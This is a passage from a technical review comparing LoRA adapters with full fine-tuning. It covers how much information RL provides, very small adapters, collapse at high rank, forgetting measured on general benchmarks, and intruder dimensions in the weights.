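That is 1 bit for a problem the model solves half the time, 0.47 bits for one it solves 10% of the time, and 0.08 bits for one it solves 1% of the time. Problems the model always or never solves provide no information.

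Thinking Machines used about 10,000 problems from the MATH dataset and 32 answers to each. With at most 1 bit per answer, the run provided no more than about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters. At the 2 bits per parameter assumed for supervised training, it could store 6 million bits, about 19 times that amount. Supervised training on the same number of 1,000-token answers, at 1 bit per token, would provide 320 million bits, about 53 times what the adapter could store.

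*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason why the sampled text need not take up much space in the adapter. Features of an answer unrelated to its correctness appear in right and wrong answers alike, so their effects tend to cancel over many samples, while the effects of features that help the model reach the right answer accumulate. In supervised training, every token of the reference answer counts as correct, so the model also has to learn incidental details of wording.

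### What the bound leaves out

The bound applies to policy-gradient methods with a single reward at the end of each answer. Thinking Machines points out that other kinds of RL could extract much more information, for instance by training a model to predict what it will observe. A separate reward for each step of an answer would also provide more.

The bound also counts information about the reward, which is different from the size of the change in the model's behavior. Someone with the base model, the problems, the training program and its random seed could repeat the run exactly by using the 320,000 marks, which fit in a 40-kilobyte file. The file therefore fully describes the trained model, but only for someone who repeats the training. An adapter has to express the result directly as a low-rank change to the weights, and the bound doesn't guarantee that a suitable change exists.

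Learning a few bits of information can also require a large change to the model. If the check rewarded answers in a language the model barely knew, the rewards would quickly identify the language, but the model would still have to learn its vocabulary and grammar. In practice, policy-gradient training would probably fail to teach them, because a model that never earns a reward has zero advantages throughout and so learns nothing.

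Nor does the bound cover training dynamics, such as the effect of a poorly chosen learning rate.

### Rank 1 on mathematics problems

Thinking Machines tested its prediction on MATH, a collection of competition problems, and on GSM8K. It used the base version of Llama-3.1-8B because Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 were pretrained on data that improves their mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what they learned from RL. When learning rates were searched separately for each condition, LoRA matched the peak accuracy of full fine-tuning even at rank 1, within the noise of RL training.

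The best learning rate for LoRA was again about 10 times that of full fine-tuning. LoRA also worked well over a wider range of learning rates than full fine-tuning did, whereas Biderman and colleagues had found LoRA more sensitive to the learning rate in instruction tuning. Adapters on attention alone did worse than adapters on the feed-forward matrices, as in supervised training. Even a rank-1 adapter has more capacity than RL needs, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to explain that difference.

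In a larger experiment, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, a dataset of about 103,000 problems, generally harder than those in MATH. Answers were limited to 8,192 tokens to speed up the runs. With the best learning rate for each condition, adapters of different ranks and full fine-tuning improved almost identically, and their scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions were similar. Both methods produced longer reasoning, in which the model checked its work and backtracked from mistakes. Qwen is one of the model families that Thinking Machines had avoided in the first experiment, so this base model may have needed less teaching.

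In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) compared their own LoRA runs with models that other groups had trained with full-parameter RL. They and the other groups all started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to reason from a larger model's answers. For each full-parameter model, they trained an adapter on the same data with a similar reward. They tested both on six sets of mathematics and science questions, on which the starting model averaged 41.2%.

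| Training setup | LoRA | Full-parameter RL |
|---|---|---|
| STILL-3 | 48.2% | 44.9% |
| DeepScaleR | 48.4% | 48.7% |
| Open-RS1 | 48.6% | 44.5% |
| Open-RS2 | 50.6% | 41.6% |
| Open-RS3 | 49.5% | 46.1% |

The adapters' lead is probably exaggerated. Wang and colleagues evaluated several checkpoints from each LoRA run on these six tests and reported the best, while each full-parameter model had only one published version. Three of the tests have only 30 or 40 questions each, so a few lucky answers can move the average noticeably. The training budgets also differed. The results still show that LoRA can produce most or all of the gain other groups got from full-parameter RL on this model.

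Rank had little effect. On a set of 1,390 problems, ranks 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 all averaged between 47.0% and 48.9%, with the highest score at rank 16. This fits the information bound, since the best adapter overall had trained for about half a pass through 7,000 problems, with four answers to each, and so had received at most about 14,000 bits of reward information.

### Thirteen trained parameters

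Even a rank-1 adapter has millions of parameters, so Morris and colleagues designed TinyLoRA to go lower. For each weight matrix W, it takes the strongest pieces of W's singular value decomposition and trains only how to recombine them:

W' = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V contain the chosen pieces, two per matrix in the main experiments. P₁ to Pᵤ are small random matrices that stay fixed, and training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ. Several weight matrices can share the same numbers. If they all do, the whole model has only u trained parameters, and u can be as small as one. The method resembles the fixed random projection that Aghajanyan and colleagues used to measure intrinsic dimension, but it restricts the change to directions that are already strong in the model.

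Morris and colleagues compared RL with supervised training on GSM8K, starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They tried seven learning rates at each adapter size and averaged over three seeds. They report a baseline of 76%. RL reached 91% with 13 parameters and 95% with 120, while supervised training reached 83% and 84%. Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL.

At 16 bits each, 13 parameters take up 208 bits. The run used 7,500 problems, with four answers to each, over three passes. That makes 90,000 answers and at most 90,000 bits of reward information. The adapter could retain at most 208 of those bits, so the useful information on this task was far below the 90,000-bit bound.

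Besides the amount of information, RL may have done better because the model trained on its own answers. The supervised runs used answers from elsewhere, which may have been unlike the model's own. Morris and colleagues note that supervised training on the model's own outputs could behave differently.

The size of the gain on GSM8K is also uncertain. A table in the same paper lists the untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K and a 13-parameter adapter trained on harder problems at 91.8%, a gain of 3.6 points instead of 15. The table's baselines come from an earlier paper by another group, and the two evaluations may have used different prompts or rules for extracting answers. If so, part of the 15-point gain could come from learning to answer in the required format.

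The harder problems show more clearly what very small adapters can and cannot do. Morris and colleagues trained on 8,523 difficult problems and averaged the scores on six mathematics tests, including GSM8K.

| Average over six tests | Untrained | 13 or 16 parameters | 196 or 252 parameters | 100,352 or 129,024 parameters | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7% | 37.1% | 45.0% | 46.9% | 48.0% |
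| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3% | 50.1% | 53.2% | 54.6% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 37.2% | not reported | 43.7% | 55.0% | 59.5% |

On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training 13 parameters gave 66% of the gain from full fine-tuning, training 196 gave 87%, and training 100,352 gave 96%. The smaller instruction-tuned model needed more parameters to come as close to full fine-tuning. On Qwen2.5-7B-Math, a model specialized in mathematics, training even 100,352 parameters gave only 80% of the gain and scored 4.5 points below full fine-tuning.

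About two-thirds of that 4.5-point gap comes from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which have 30 and 40 problems, so much of it amounts to about three problems on each test. But the adapter was also 3.2 points behind on GSM8K, which has over a thousand test problems, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Morris and colleagues took the full fine-tuning scores from the same earlier paper as the baselines and did not repeat those runs. They followed its training settings, but the comparison is weaker than if one laboratory had run both methods. An ordinary rank-1 adapter on a model of this size has more than 20 times as many parameters as the largest adapter in the table, so the gap is not evidence against rank-1 LoRA.

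The results also depend on the model family. Llama models needed about 10 times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture or pretraining are the cause, and note that other researchers suspect Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems.

### High ranks that failed to learn

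Kazakov and Javat (2026) found in *Structure Over Scale* that a larger adapter could be harmful in RL. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on the 5,399 hardest problems in DeepMath, making one pass with eight answers to each problem. LoRA scored 79.3% at ranks 1 and 4, between 76% and 78% at ranks 8 to 32, 73.1% at rank 64, 4.7% at rank 128, and 2.3% at rank 256.

Full fine-tuning scored 77.3% with the same random seed. Two more seeds gave 77.7% and 64.5%, so the three averaged 73.2%. Low-rank LoRA therefore appears to have matched full fine-tuning in this study too, though the results vary too much for a precise comparison. The scores appear to measure accuracy on the training problems late in each run, because the scores for the largest batch size equal the final values of the training curves. They show how well each method learned to earn the reward, but may not reflect how well it would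 do on new problems.

A shortage of capacity cannot explain the collapse, because the run provided at most about 43,000 bits of information and the failing adapters had 348 and 696 million parameters. Noise from small batches was another possible cause, so Kazakov and Javat repeated the test with larger batches. They made only one pass through the data, so larger batches also meant fewer updates.

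| LoRA rank | 64 answers per batch (674 updates) | 128 answers (337 updates) | 256 answers (168 updates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 78.1% | 64.0% | 20.3% |
| 64 | 73.1% | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| 128 | 4.7% | 4.1% | 3.3% |
| 256 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 3.5% |

Larger batches made the problem worse, and rank 64 failed as well. A second seed gave nearly the same results for rank 64 and again left rank 256 near zero. Sampling 16 answers per problem instead of 8 raised rank 256 only to 6.6%. DoRA and QuanTA, two adapter variants that constrain the update differently, kept learning at every batch size tested, although DoRA fell to 22.5% at the largest.

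Kazakov and Javat used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and α = 32 for every LoRA run, and they acknowledge that tuning the learning rate for each rank could move the point of collapse. The training curves for the largest batches suggest that this tuning matters. The curves for the high-rank adapters stayed near zero throughout, rather than rising and then falling, which looks more like the result of updates that were too small or too few than of instability from large ones.

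Such a delay could be much more damaging when training starts from a base model. The model had to learn both the required answer format and the mathematics from rewards alone. Once a model starts getting answers right, it receives more rewards and learns faster. A slightly slower adapter might not have reached that point before the single pass ended, especially since the learning rate fell during the run. This would explain why lower ranks failed with fewer updates, but Kazakov and Javat did not test it.

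There is also evidence against a simple learning-rate explanation. Thinking Machines used the same value of α and found that the best rate hardly changed with rank, so a rate that works at rank 64 should not fail completely at rank 128. Kazakov and Javat report that Thinking Machines had also trained the same base model at rank 128 without a collapse. Running ranks 128 and 256 at several higher rates, and for more updates, would show whether the settings caused the collapse.

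In this study, full fine-tuning averaged 1.4% on 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026 that were not in the training data, while rank-16 LoRA averaged 10.0%. The averages cover 32 attempts per problem but only one trained model per method. Training results varied too much for this test to establish that full-parameter RL generally transfers less well.

### Tasks on which rank mattered

Kazakov and Javat also trained models on 10,000 logic puzzles from the Enigmata collection and tested them on separate puzzles. LoRA at rank 8 scored 11.8%, compared with 19.1% for full fine-tuning. The study used one seed per method and did not try other LoRA ranks on the puzzles, so the gap could come from the settings. Still, most of the evidence that LoRA matches full fine-tuning comes from mathematics, and this result is a reason to be cautious about assuming the same for other subjects.

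In tests of the training library prime-rl, kalomaze's *RL Learning with LoRA* found that the effect of rank depended on the task. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had to sort names alphabetically as new ones arrived over several turns of conversation. A rank-1 adapter learned this well, though full fine-tuning stayed slightly ahead. On a task that involved putting shuffled sentences back into a sensible order, ranks 1 and 4 lagged behind ranks 16 and 64 over 100 training steps. The differences between ranks were larger still when a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics problems with long reasoning.

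These gaps may reflect how fast the adapters learned rather than how much they could learn. kalomaze scaled the adapters by α/√r instead of α/r to keep gradient sizes similar across ranks. If the optimizer was Adam, gradient size hardly affects step size, so the α/√r rule would make a rank-64 adapter start learning eight times as fast as a rank-1 adapter at the same learning rate. kalomaze also noted that the rank-1 score was still rising when the sentence-ordering run ended, and doubted that low ranks would do worse in a longer run.

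*Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti, 2026) reports that high rank was needed in tests on five models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. Each run had 24 hours on one GPU, which could mean fewer than 300 updates. Rank-8 adapters learned little. Rank 256 improved the training reward of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and DeepScaleR-1.5B, a model that had already had extensive RL. DeepScaleR's score on AIME 2024 rose from 28.9% to 40.0%, but the other two models' scores on the competition problems hardly changed.

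At the same high rank, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had specialized training in mathematics, lost much of its accuracy on a set of 500 MATH problems, and Qwen3-0.6B also got worse. At lower ranks, their performance mostly stayed the same. Khan and colleagues attribute the losses to noisy updates that disrupted the models' existing abilities.

So few updates are very unlikely to have used up the capacity of a rank-8 adapter, so its poor results more likely come from slow learning. This study is also difficult to compare with the others because the hardware had too little memory for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning with the same 24-hour limit might have had the same problems as rank 256, or different ones.

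### Abilities already in the base model

RL may need so few parameters because it mostly makes a model use abilities it already has. Wang and colleagues suggest that their adapters quickly learned the format of a good reasoning answer while leaving the model's knowledge intact. In their training logs, the best checkpoint usually came just before answer length and the format rewards became unstable. Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that their smallest adapters may have learned little more than to write longer solutions.

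In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared four pairs of models, each a base model and its RL-trained version. The base model answered 500 mathematics problems, always choosing its most likely token, and the researchers checked which token the RL model would have preferred at each position. The two disagreed at only 1% to 4% of positions. Where they disagreed, the RL model's choice was almost always among the base model's five most likely tokens, and on average it ranked about second. The base model was also much less certain at these positions than elsewhere.

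Akgül and colleagues replaced the base model's token with the RL model's wherever the two disagreed, and the result matched the RL model's accuracy exactly. This was nearly guaranteed, because replacing all of those tokens reproduces the RL model's own answer. A more informative second test used the RL model's token only at positions where the base model was uncertain. This changed between 1.2% and 8.3% of tokens and reproduced the full gain for one pair of models and much of it for the others.

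Akgül and colleagues then tested whether a low-rank update could reproduce the effect of RL. They trained rank-32 adapters on the attention matrices to imitate the RL models' token probabilities, using answers to only 100 problems. The adapters matched the RL models' accuracy on the 500 MATH problems and on GSM8K, so a good low-rank solution existed for all four pairs. A similar test is still missing for the high-rank changes in continued pretraining.

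A model that changes only slightly at a few positions may still have learned something new. Knowing which step to take at the few uncertain points in a proof, for example, could be a real skill. Akgül and colleagues also cite earlier work in which base models overtook their RL-trained versions when both had many attempts at each problem. That supports the idea that RL makes existing solutions more likely, at least in the models tested. Other work they cite found real gains from RL on problems that were hard for the model but not out of reach.

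If this account is right, small adapters match full fine-tuning in RL only when the base model can already solve some of the training problems. Kazakov and Javat ran adapters on two other base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Apertus-8B, with the same hard DeepMath problems. No adapter scored above 4% with either model. But on the easier MATH problems, Llama-3.1-8B with rank-16 LoRA averaged 30.2% over three seeds.

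Kazakov and Javat suggest that the amount of pretraining explains the difference, since Qwen3-8B was pretrained on about 36 trillion tokens and Llama and Apertus on about 15 trillion each. A simpler possibility is that Llama and Apertus solved too few of the hard problems to receive useful rewards, in which case full fine-tuning would have failed too. Kazakov and Javat ran full fine-tuning only on Qwen3-8B, so their results cannot show whether the adapters caused the failures.

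### Longer runs, agents and mixture-of-experts models

The information bound can be used to estimate when a longer run might fill a small adapter. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained with RL directly from a base model, learned from about 5.3 million answers, which provided at most 5.3 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B could just about store those bits, and a rank-16 adapter could store about 18 times that amount. Thinking Machines predicts that LoRA could reproduce DeepSeek's result but has not reported trying it. Its own MATH run used about a sixteenth as many answers as DeepSeek's run.

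An agent that works through a long task, such as fixing a software bug over hundreds of steps, also receives at most 1 bit of information per attempt if the only reward is success or failure at the end. Long tasks would then need no more capacity per attempt than short ones, although each bit would take far more computation. Developers often want to give partial credit to make such training more efficient, which raises the number of bits. An agent may also need to learn facts about tools or software that the base model doesn't know, which would make its training more like supervised learning of new material. The sorting task that kalomaze used has several turns but is much simpler than this kind of work.

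The RL scores above come from dense models with at most about 8 billion parameters. In mixture-of-experts models, developers also have to decide how to divide an adapter among the experts, the model's parallel feed-forward blocks. In its supervised experiments, Thinking Machines gave each expert its own adapter, with a rank equal to the total rank divided by the number of experts active at a time, which was eight. Under that rule the smallest adapter has a total rank of 8 and includes parameters even for experts that a task rarely uses. Thinking Machines lists the best way to adapt these models as an open question, and Kazakov and Javat also leave open whether their high-rank collapse would occur in them.

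## How much adapters reduce forgetting

Further training can damage abilities a model already had. An adapter may limit this damage because it can change each weight matrix in only a few directions, which could make up for its slower learning. The benefit varies widely with the training data, and some of it may come from the choice of learning rate.

### How researchers measure forgetting

The most direct measure of forgetting is the loss on text like the model's pretraining data, because a rise in that loss means the model has become worse at its original task. But most developers do not publish their pretraining data, as *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) points out for Llama 3.2, so researchers have to use similar text or benchmarks.

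Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting by average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a described event. In WinoGrande, it works out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and in ARC-Challenge, it answers school science questions. The tests use the probabilities the model gives the options, so it cannot lose points for badly formatted answers. Random guessing would average about 33%. The tests do not cover other abilities that fine-tuning may damage, such as refusing harmful requests.

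### Scores after training on code and mathematics

The table gives this average for the Llama-2-7B models from the continued-pretraining and instruction-tuning experiments. A higher score means less forgetting.

| Training data | Rank 16 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw code, 20 billion tokens | 63.5% | 62.6% | 61.7% | 54.5% |
| Mathematical web pages, 20 billion tokens | 63.7% | 62.7% | 61.6% | 61.8% |
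| Code instructions, 4 passes | 65.2% | 63.2% | 63.1% | 51.2% |
| Code instructions, 16 passes | 60.9% | 51.0% | 51.7% | 41.4% |
| Mathematics instructions, 4 passes | 61.6% | 60.8% | 59.9% | 59.0% |
| Mathematics instructions, 16 passes | 59.6% | 56.8% | 56.7% | 55.9% |

On code, every adapter forgot much less than full fine-tuning. After 16 passes through the code instructions, full fine-tuning scored only about eight points above random guessing. The rank-16 adapter scored higher after 16 passes than full fine-tuning did after one (59.5%). On mathematics, the rank-256 adapter had almost no advantage over full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues saw the least forgetting on the mathematical web pages, which are mostly ordinary English.

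Forgetting generally increased with rank and training length. Instruction tuning caused more forgetting than continued pretraining, even though 16 passes through the code instructions amount to only about 1.2 billion tokens.

### Whether adapters forget less because they learn less

An untrained adapter causes no forgetting, so a low-rank adapter that has learned little should also cause little forgetting. A fair comparison therefore requires models with similar scores on the new task. The next table pairs a rank-256 adapter with a full fine-tuning run with a similar score on programming or mathematics problems.

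| Training data | Rank 256: new task | Rank 256: general tests | Full fine-tuning: new task | Full fine-tuning: general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw code | 22.4% (20 billion tokens) | 61.7% | 21.8% (4 billion tokens) | 59.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 20.3% (16 billion tokens) | 62.0% | 22.4% (4 billion tokens) | 62.9% |
| Code instructions | 49.8% (4 passes) | 63.1% | 49.7% (8 passes) | 44.6% |
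| Mathematics instructions | 62.5% (4 passes) | 59.9% | 64.1% (2 passes) | 59.9% |

When trained on raw code, LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning mostly because it learns less. After 20 billion tokens, it scored 7.2 points higher on the general tests, but only 1.8 points higher than a full fine-tuning run that had learned about as much. When trained on code instructions, LoRA solved as many programming problems as full fine-tuning and scored 18.5 points higher on the general tests, so learning less does not explain its advantage there.

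Full fine-tuning did better than the adapter on mathematics. After 4 billion tokens of web pages, it had learned more than the adapter did at any point and had forgotten no more. Its mathematics score then rose to 29.3%, while it lost only about one more point on the general tests. On the mathematics instructions, it learned slightly more than the adapter for the same amount of forgetting.

Biderman and colleagues conclude that LoRA can offer the better trade-off for code and full fine-tuning for mathematics, but that differences between datasets make it hard to state a general rule. Their test on the broader Tülu mixture supports this caution, because full fine-tuning scored highest on the general tests after two passes, at 66.0%, and lowest after six, at 62.1%.

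### The learning rate as an alternative explanation

Full fine-tuning may have forgotten so much on code because of its learning rate. The researchers chose rates that worked well for learning, and the ratio between the two methods' rates differed across datasets.

| Training data | LoRA's rate at rank 256, as a multiple of full fine-tuning's | LoRA's lead on general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Raw code, 20 billion tokens | 1 | 7.2 points |
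| Code instructions, 4 passes | 2 | 11.9 points |
| Mathematical web pages, 20 billion tokens | 4 | −0.2 points |
| Mathematics instructions, 4 passes | 5 | 0.9 points |
| Tülu-v2-mix, 4 passes | 20 | −0.3 points |

LoRA had a large lead only on the two datasets where full fine-tuning's learning rate was at least half of LoRA's. Both datasets are code, so the table cannot separate the effects of learning rate and subject matter.

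*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) tests the effect of the learning rate directly. When the study used only the best rate for learning, LoRA again learned less and forgot less than full fine-tuning. When it also considered lower rates, it always found a full fine-tuning checkpoint that beat LoRA on both measures. One of its comparisons uses GPT-2, a much older and smaller model than Llama-2-7B, and trains it with the same optimizer as in pretraining. According to the study, full fine-tuning forgets less when it uses the pretraining optimizer. Biderman and colleagues used LionW on a model that Meta had pretrained with AdamW, which may have made full fine-tuning look worse.

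A lower learning rate does not always reduce forgetting without hurting performance on the new task. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models on correct answers that the same models had written before training. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth reduced forgetting, but the models scored lower on the new task, even after ten passes over the data instead of two.

### Other ways to limit forgetting

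Biderman and colleagues also tested whether two common methods for preventing overfitting reduce forgetting as well as LoRA does when a model trains on the code instructions. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at each step, and attention dropout randomly ignores some connections between tokens during training. With either method, the model learned and forgot about as much as with plain full fine-tuning, and weight decay made results worse after eight passes. The rank-256 adapter learned as much as these models and forgot less.

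This is a fairly weak test of full fine-tuning. Weight decay pulls the weights toward zero, not toward their original values, so there is little reason to expect it to preserve old abilities. The comparison did not include a more common remedy, which is to mix some data like the original training data into the new training set.

*Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six adapter methods in twelve settings, with each method's learning rate chosen by score on the new task. Plain LoRA had the lowest average forgetting in nine of the twelve settings.

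### Intruder dimensions

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) examined the weights to explain how an adapter damages old abilities, which the scores do not show. Singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into rank-1 pieces, each with a strength σ, an output direction u and an input direction v. The strongest directions in a fully fine-tuned matrix closely resembled those of the original, while some of the strongest in a LoRA-trained matrix resembled none of the original ones. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these new directions intruder dimensions.

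A singular vector y of the updated matrix is an intruder dimension if:

max over i of cos(y, xᵢ) < ε

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the singular vectors of the original matrix, and ε is a chosen threshold. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. To count intruders, the researchers decomposed the original and fine-tuned versions of each matrix, compared the ten strongest output directions of the fine-tuned version with every output direction of the original, and added up the intruders across the whole model.

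A new singular vector can differ greatly from every original one, even though the originals together span the whole space. In a space with n dimensions, an equal mixture of all n original vectors has a cosine of only 1/√n with each, which is 0.016 for a width of 4096. A strong rank-1 update can produce such a vector. If the update adds a random direction with a larger singular value than any in the original matrix, that direction becomes the new top singular vector.

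On Llama-2-7B, adapters had intruders at ranks up to 256. An adapter of rank 2048 trained on mathematics had none among its strongest directions, and full fine-tuning almost never produced any. Training both A and B seems to contribute to intruders. When Shuttleworth and colleagues froze A with all its singular values equal and trained only B, the number of strong intruders fell sharply.

*VeFA* (2025) criticizes comparing individual vectors by their cosines. Training can rearrange singular vectors within the same space, which lowers the cosines without showing that the model has lost any knowledge. Reordering the vectors would not create an intruder under the definition above, because each new vector is compared with all the old ones. But at a threshold of 0.5, an even mixture of more than four old vectors would. *VeFA* instead defines intruders relative to the space that the original vectors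 span.

### When LoRA forgets more than full fine-tuning

Shuttleworth and colleagues also compared forgetting at nearly equal accuracy. They trained RoBERTa-Base on six classification tasks and measured its loss on a sample of its pretraining text. On one task, judging how two sentences relate, full fine-tuning scored 87.5% and adapters of rank 1 to 64 scored 86.8% to 87.4%. The adapters forgot less on all six tasks, so their advantage did not come simply from learning less.

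The advantage depended on the training settings. At high learning rates, a rank-8 adapter forgot more than full fine-tuning while reaching similar accuracy. Forgetting also kept growing after test accuracy stopped improving, so unnecessary training can do harm even with an adapter. When the scaling constant α was fixed at 8 instead of set to 2r, high-rank adapters reached the same accuracy but had more intruder dimensions and forgot much more.

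Across the runs with different learning rates, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting and no significant correlation with test accuracy. On Llama-2-7B, the correlation with forgetting was weaker, at 0.59. Over a sequence of six tasks, intruders accumulated and LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning, although *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that LoRA forgot less over a shorter sequence.

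### Scaling intruders down

A high learning rate could cause both intruders and forgetting without one causing the other. Shuttleworth and colleagues therefore changed the intruders directly after training. In each matrix that had any, they took the strongest intruder and multiplied its strength by λ:

W' = W + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

Setting λ = 1 leaves the model unchanged, and setting λ = 0 removes the intruder dimension. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B. Accuracy changes are relative to the fine-tuned model's score, and forgetting is how much fine-tuning raised the loss on pretraining-style text.

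| Instruction data and rank | Accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting, λ = 0.7 | Accuracy, λ = 0.3 | Forgetting, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, rank 16 | −2.7% | −28.2% | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| Mathematics, rank 64 | +0.3% | −14.2% | −5.8% | −29.1% |
| Mathematics, rank 256 | +0.5% | −15.5% | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| Code, rank 16 | −0.1% | −13.2% | −1.6% | −37.5% |
| Code, rank 64 | +0.3% | −4.3% | −5.0% | −12.7% |
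| Code, rank 256 | −0.9% | −7.0% | −4.3% | −12.8% |

The best result came from the rank-256 adapter for mathematics, where scaling the intruder dimensions to 0.3 removed a third of the forgetting with almost no loss of accuracy. The same change reduced the rank-16 adapter's accuracy by 15%. Scaling to 0.7 instead reduced accuracy by at most 2.7%. The correction is a rank-1 matrix, so a developer could store it with the adapter and leave the base weights unchanged.

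As a control on RoBERTa-Base, the researchers scaled down an original singular vector of similar strength instead of an intruder, and forgetting increased. This shows that intruders differ from the directions learned in pretraining. The control does not test whether scaling down intruders is better than shrinking the whole adapter slightly, which might also reduce forgetting with a small loss of accuracy.

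Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, derived a threshold for each layer above which an update creates an intruder. Using interventions of equal size, they found that layers over the threshold caused the forgetting, not the overall size of the update. The predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the measured one on 82% of layers. Limiting the strongest parts of the update according to these thresholds reduced forgetting by 62% on the most fragile model without hurting performance on the new task.

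Intruders explain only part of the forgetting. In every Llama-2-7B case in the table, more than half of the forgetting remained at λ = 0.3, though the researchers scaled only one intruder per matrix. Full fine-tuning on code also caused a lot of forgetting, with almost no intruders among its strongest directions.

### Divergence from the base model's outputs

A measure based on a model's outputs can apply to both kinds of update. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the base model and the trained model on prompts from the new task:

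KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) log(π₀(y)/π(y))

Here π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities that the base model and the trained model give to an output y. The sum covers all possible outputs, and the researchers average it over the prompts. This average is zero if training has not changed these probabilities, and large if the trained model is unlikely to produce what the base model would have produced. A developer can estimate it without data from the old tasks.

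Shenfeld and colleagues first tested this on a small image network. The network learned to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many different sets of answers were equally correct. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing that the network had learned to classify earlier. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. In experiments with language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

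They also calculated which correct labels would change the network's outputs least. Supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than RL did. Forgetting in this setting therefore depended on which answers the network learned to give, not on whether it learned them through supervised training or RL.

If this holds for adapters, low rank protects a model only when it keeps the outputs close to the base model's. Low rank alone can't guarantee that, because even a rank-1 adapter can change the outputs drastically if its scaling factor is large enough. This is consistent with the heavy forgetting at high learning rates. In their code experiment, Biderman and colleagues found signs that LoRA stayed closer to the base model. Out of 50 attempts at each programming problem, full fine-tuning produced fewer distinct programs than the base model, and LoRA was in between. They warn that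 this is a crude measure, because two programs can differ in format and still do the same thing.

Chen, Razin and colleagues found that the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments. Shenfeld and colleagues do not yet know why a larger change on the new task disrupts old abilities.

### Whether the training method matters more

Both groups found that RL causes much less forgetting than supervised training. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. As RL improved the model on the new task, the model's scores on six other benchmarks hardly changed. Supervised training reached similar scores on the new task only when the model also forgot substantially.

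Chen, Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on general-knowledge questions, using answers from a 70-billion-parameter model for the supervised runs. Supervised training raised the score on these questions by 11.1 points but lowered the average on other tasks, including two safety tests, by 38.5. GRPO raised the score by 14.6 points and left the average on the other tasks unchanged. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, supervised training lowered that average by 14.6 points and GRPO lowered it by 0.2.

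RL probably causes less forgetting because the model learns from its own current answers. These already have a reasonable probability, so training has to change the model less than it would to imitate answers from elsewhere. Chen, Razin and colleagues tested other explanations. Removing the penalty that keeps an RL model close to its starting point made little difference in most cases, and a simpler RL algorithm without GRPO's comparison between answers also caused little forgetting.

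A developer can get much of this benefit without RL. Chen, Razin and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of each pass, kept the correct ones, and used them for supervised training. This method matched or exceeded ordinary supervised training on the new task, with little or no forgetting. Answers written only once, before training began, reduced forgetting much less.

Switching from supervised training to RL changed scores by up to 39 points in these experiments, while rank 256 and full fine-tuning differed by at most 12 points in the first table after four passes through the code instructions. These figures come from different models and tests, so they do not show which choice matters more. They do suggest that adapters are most useful against forgetting when a developer trains on text or answers the model did not generate, especially in a domain far from ordinary English.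 In RL, full fine-tuning may cause so little forgetting that an adapter has little to prevent. Training the same model with supervised training and with RL, each with and without an adapter and at several learning rates, would show how much each choice affects forgetting.

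## Variants that raise the rank, and whether their updates stay separable

An ordinary LoRA adapter of rank r can change a weight matrix in at most r directions. Researchers have proposed dozens of variants, some to lift that limit and others to make training faster or steadier. The choice of variant also matters to developers who want to keep updates separate, because it affects how large each update's file is, whether one server can run the update alongside others without merging it, and whether removing it restores the original model exactly.

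A dense update is the least convenient to keep separate, but a developer can still store ΔW and subtract it later. For a model with 7 billion weights, ΔW takes up about 14 GB in 16-bit numbers, while a rank-16 adapter on every linear layer takes up 80 MB. Subtracting either one after it has been added may not restore the original weights exactly, because a 16-bit number holds only about three significant digits and the results are rounded. Exact removal is possible if the developer keeps a copy of the original weights or never merges the adapter.

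### Scaling, step size and starting point

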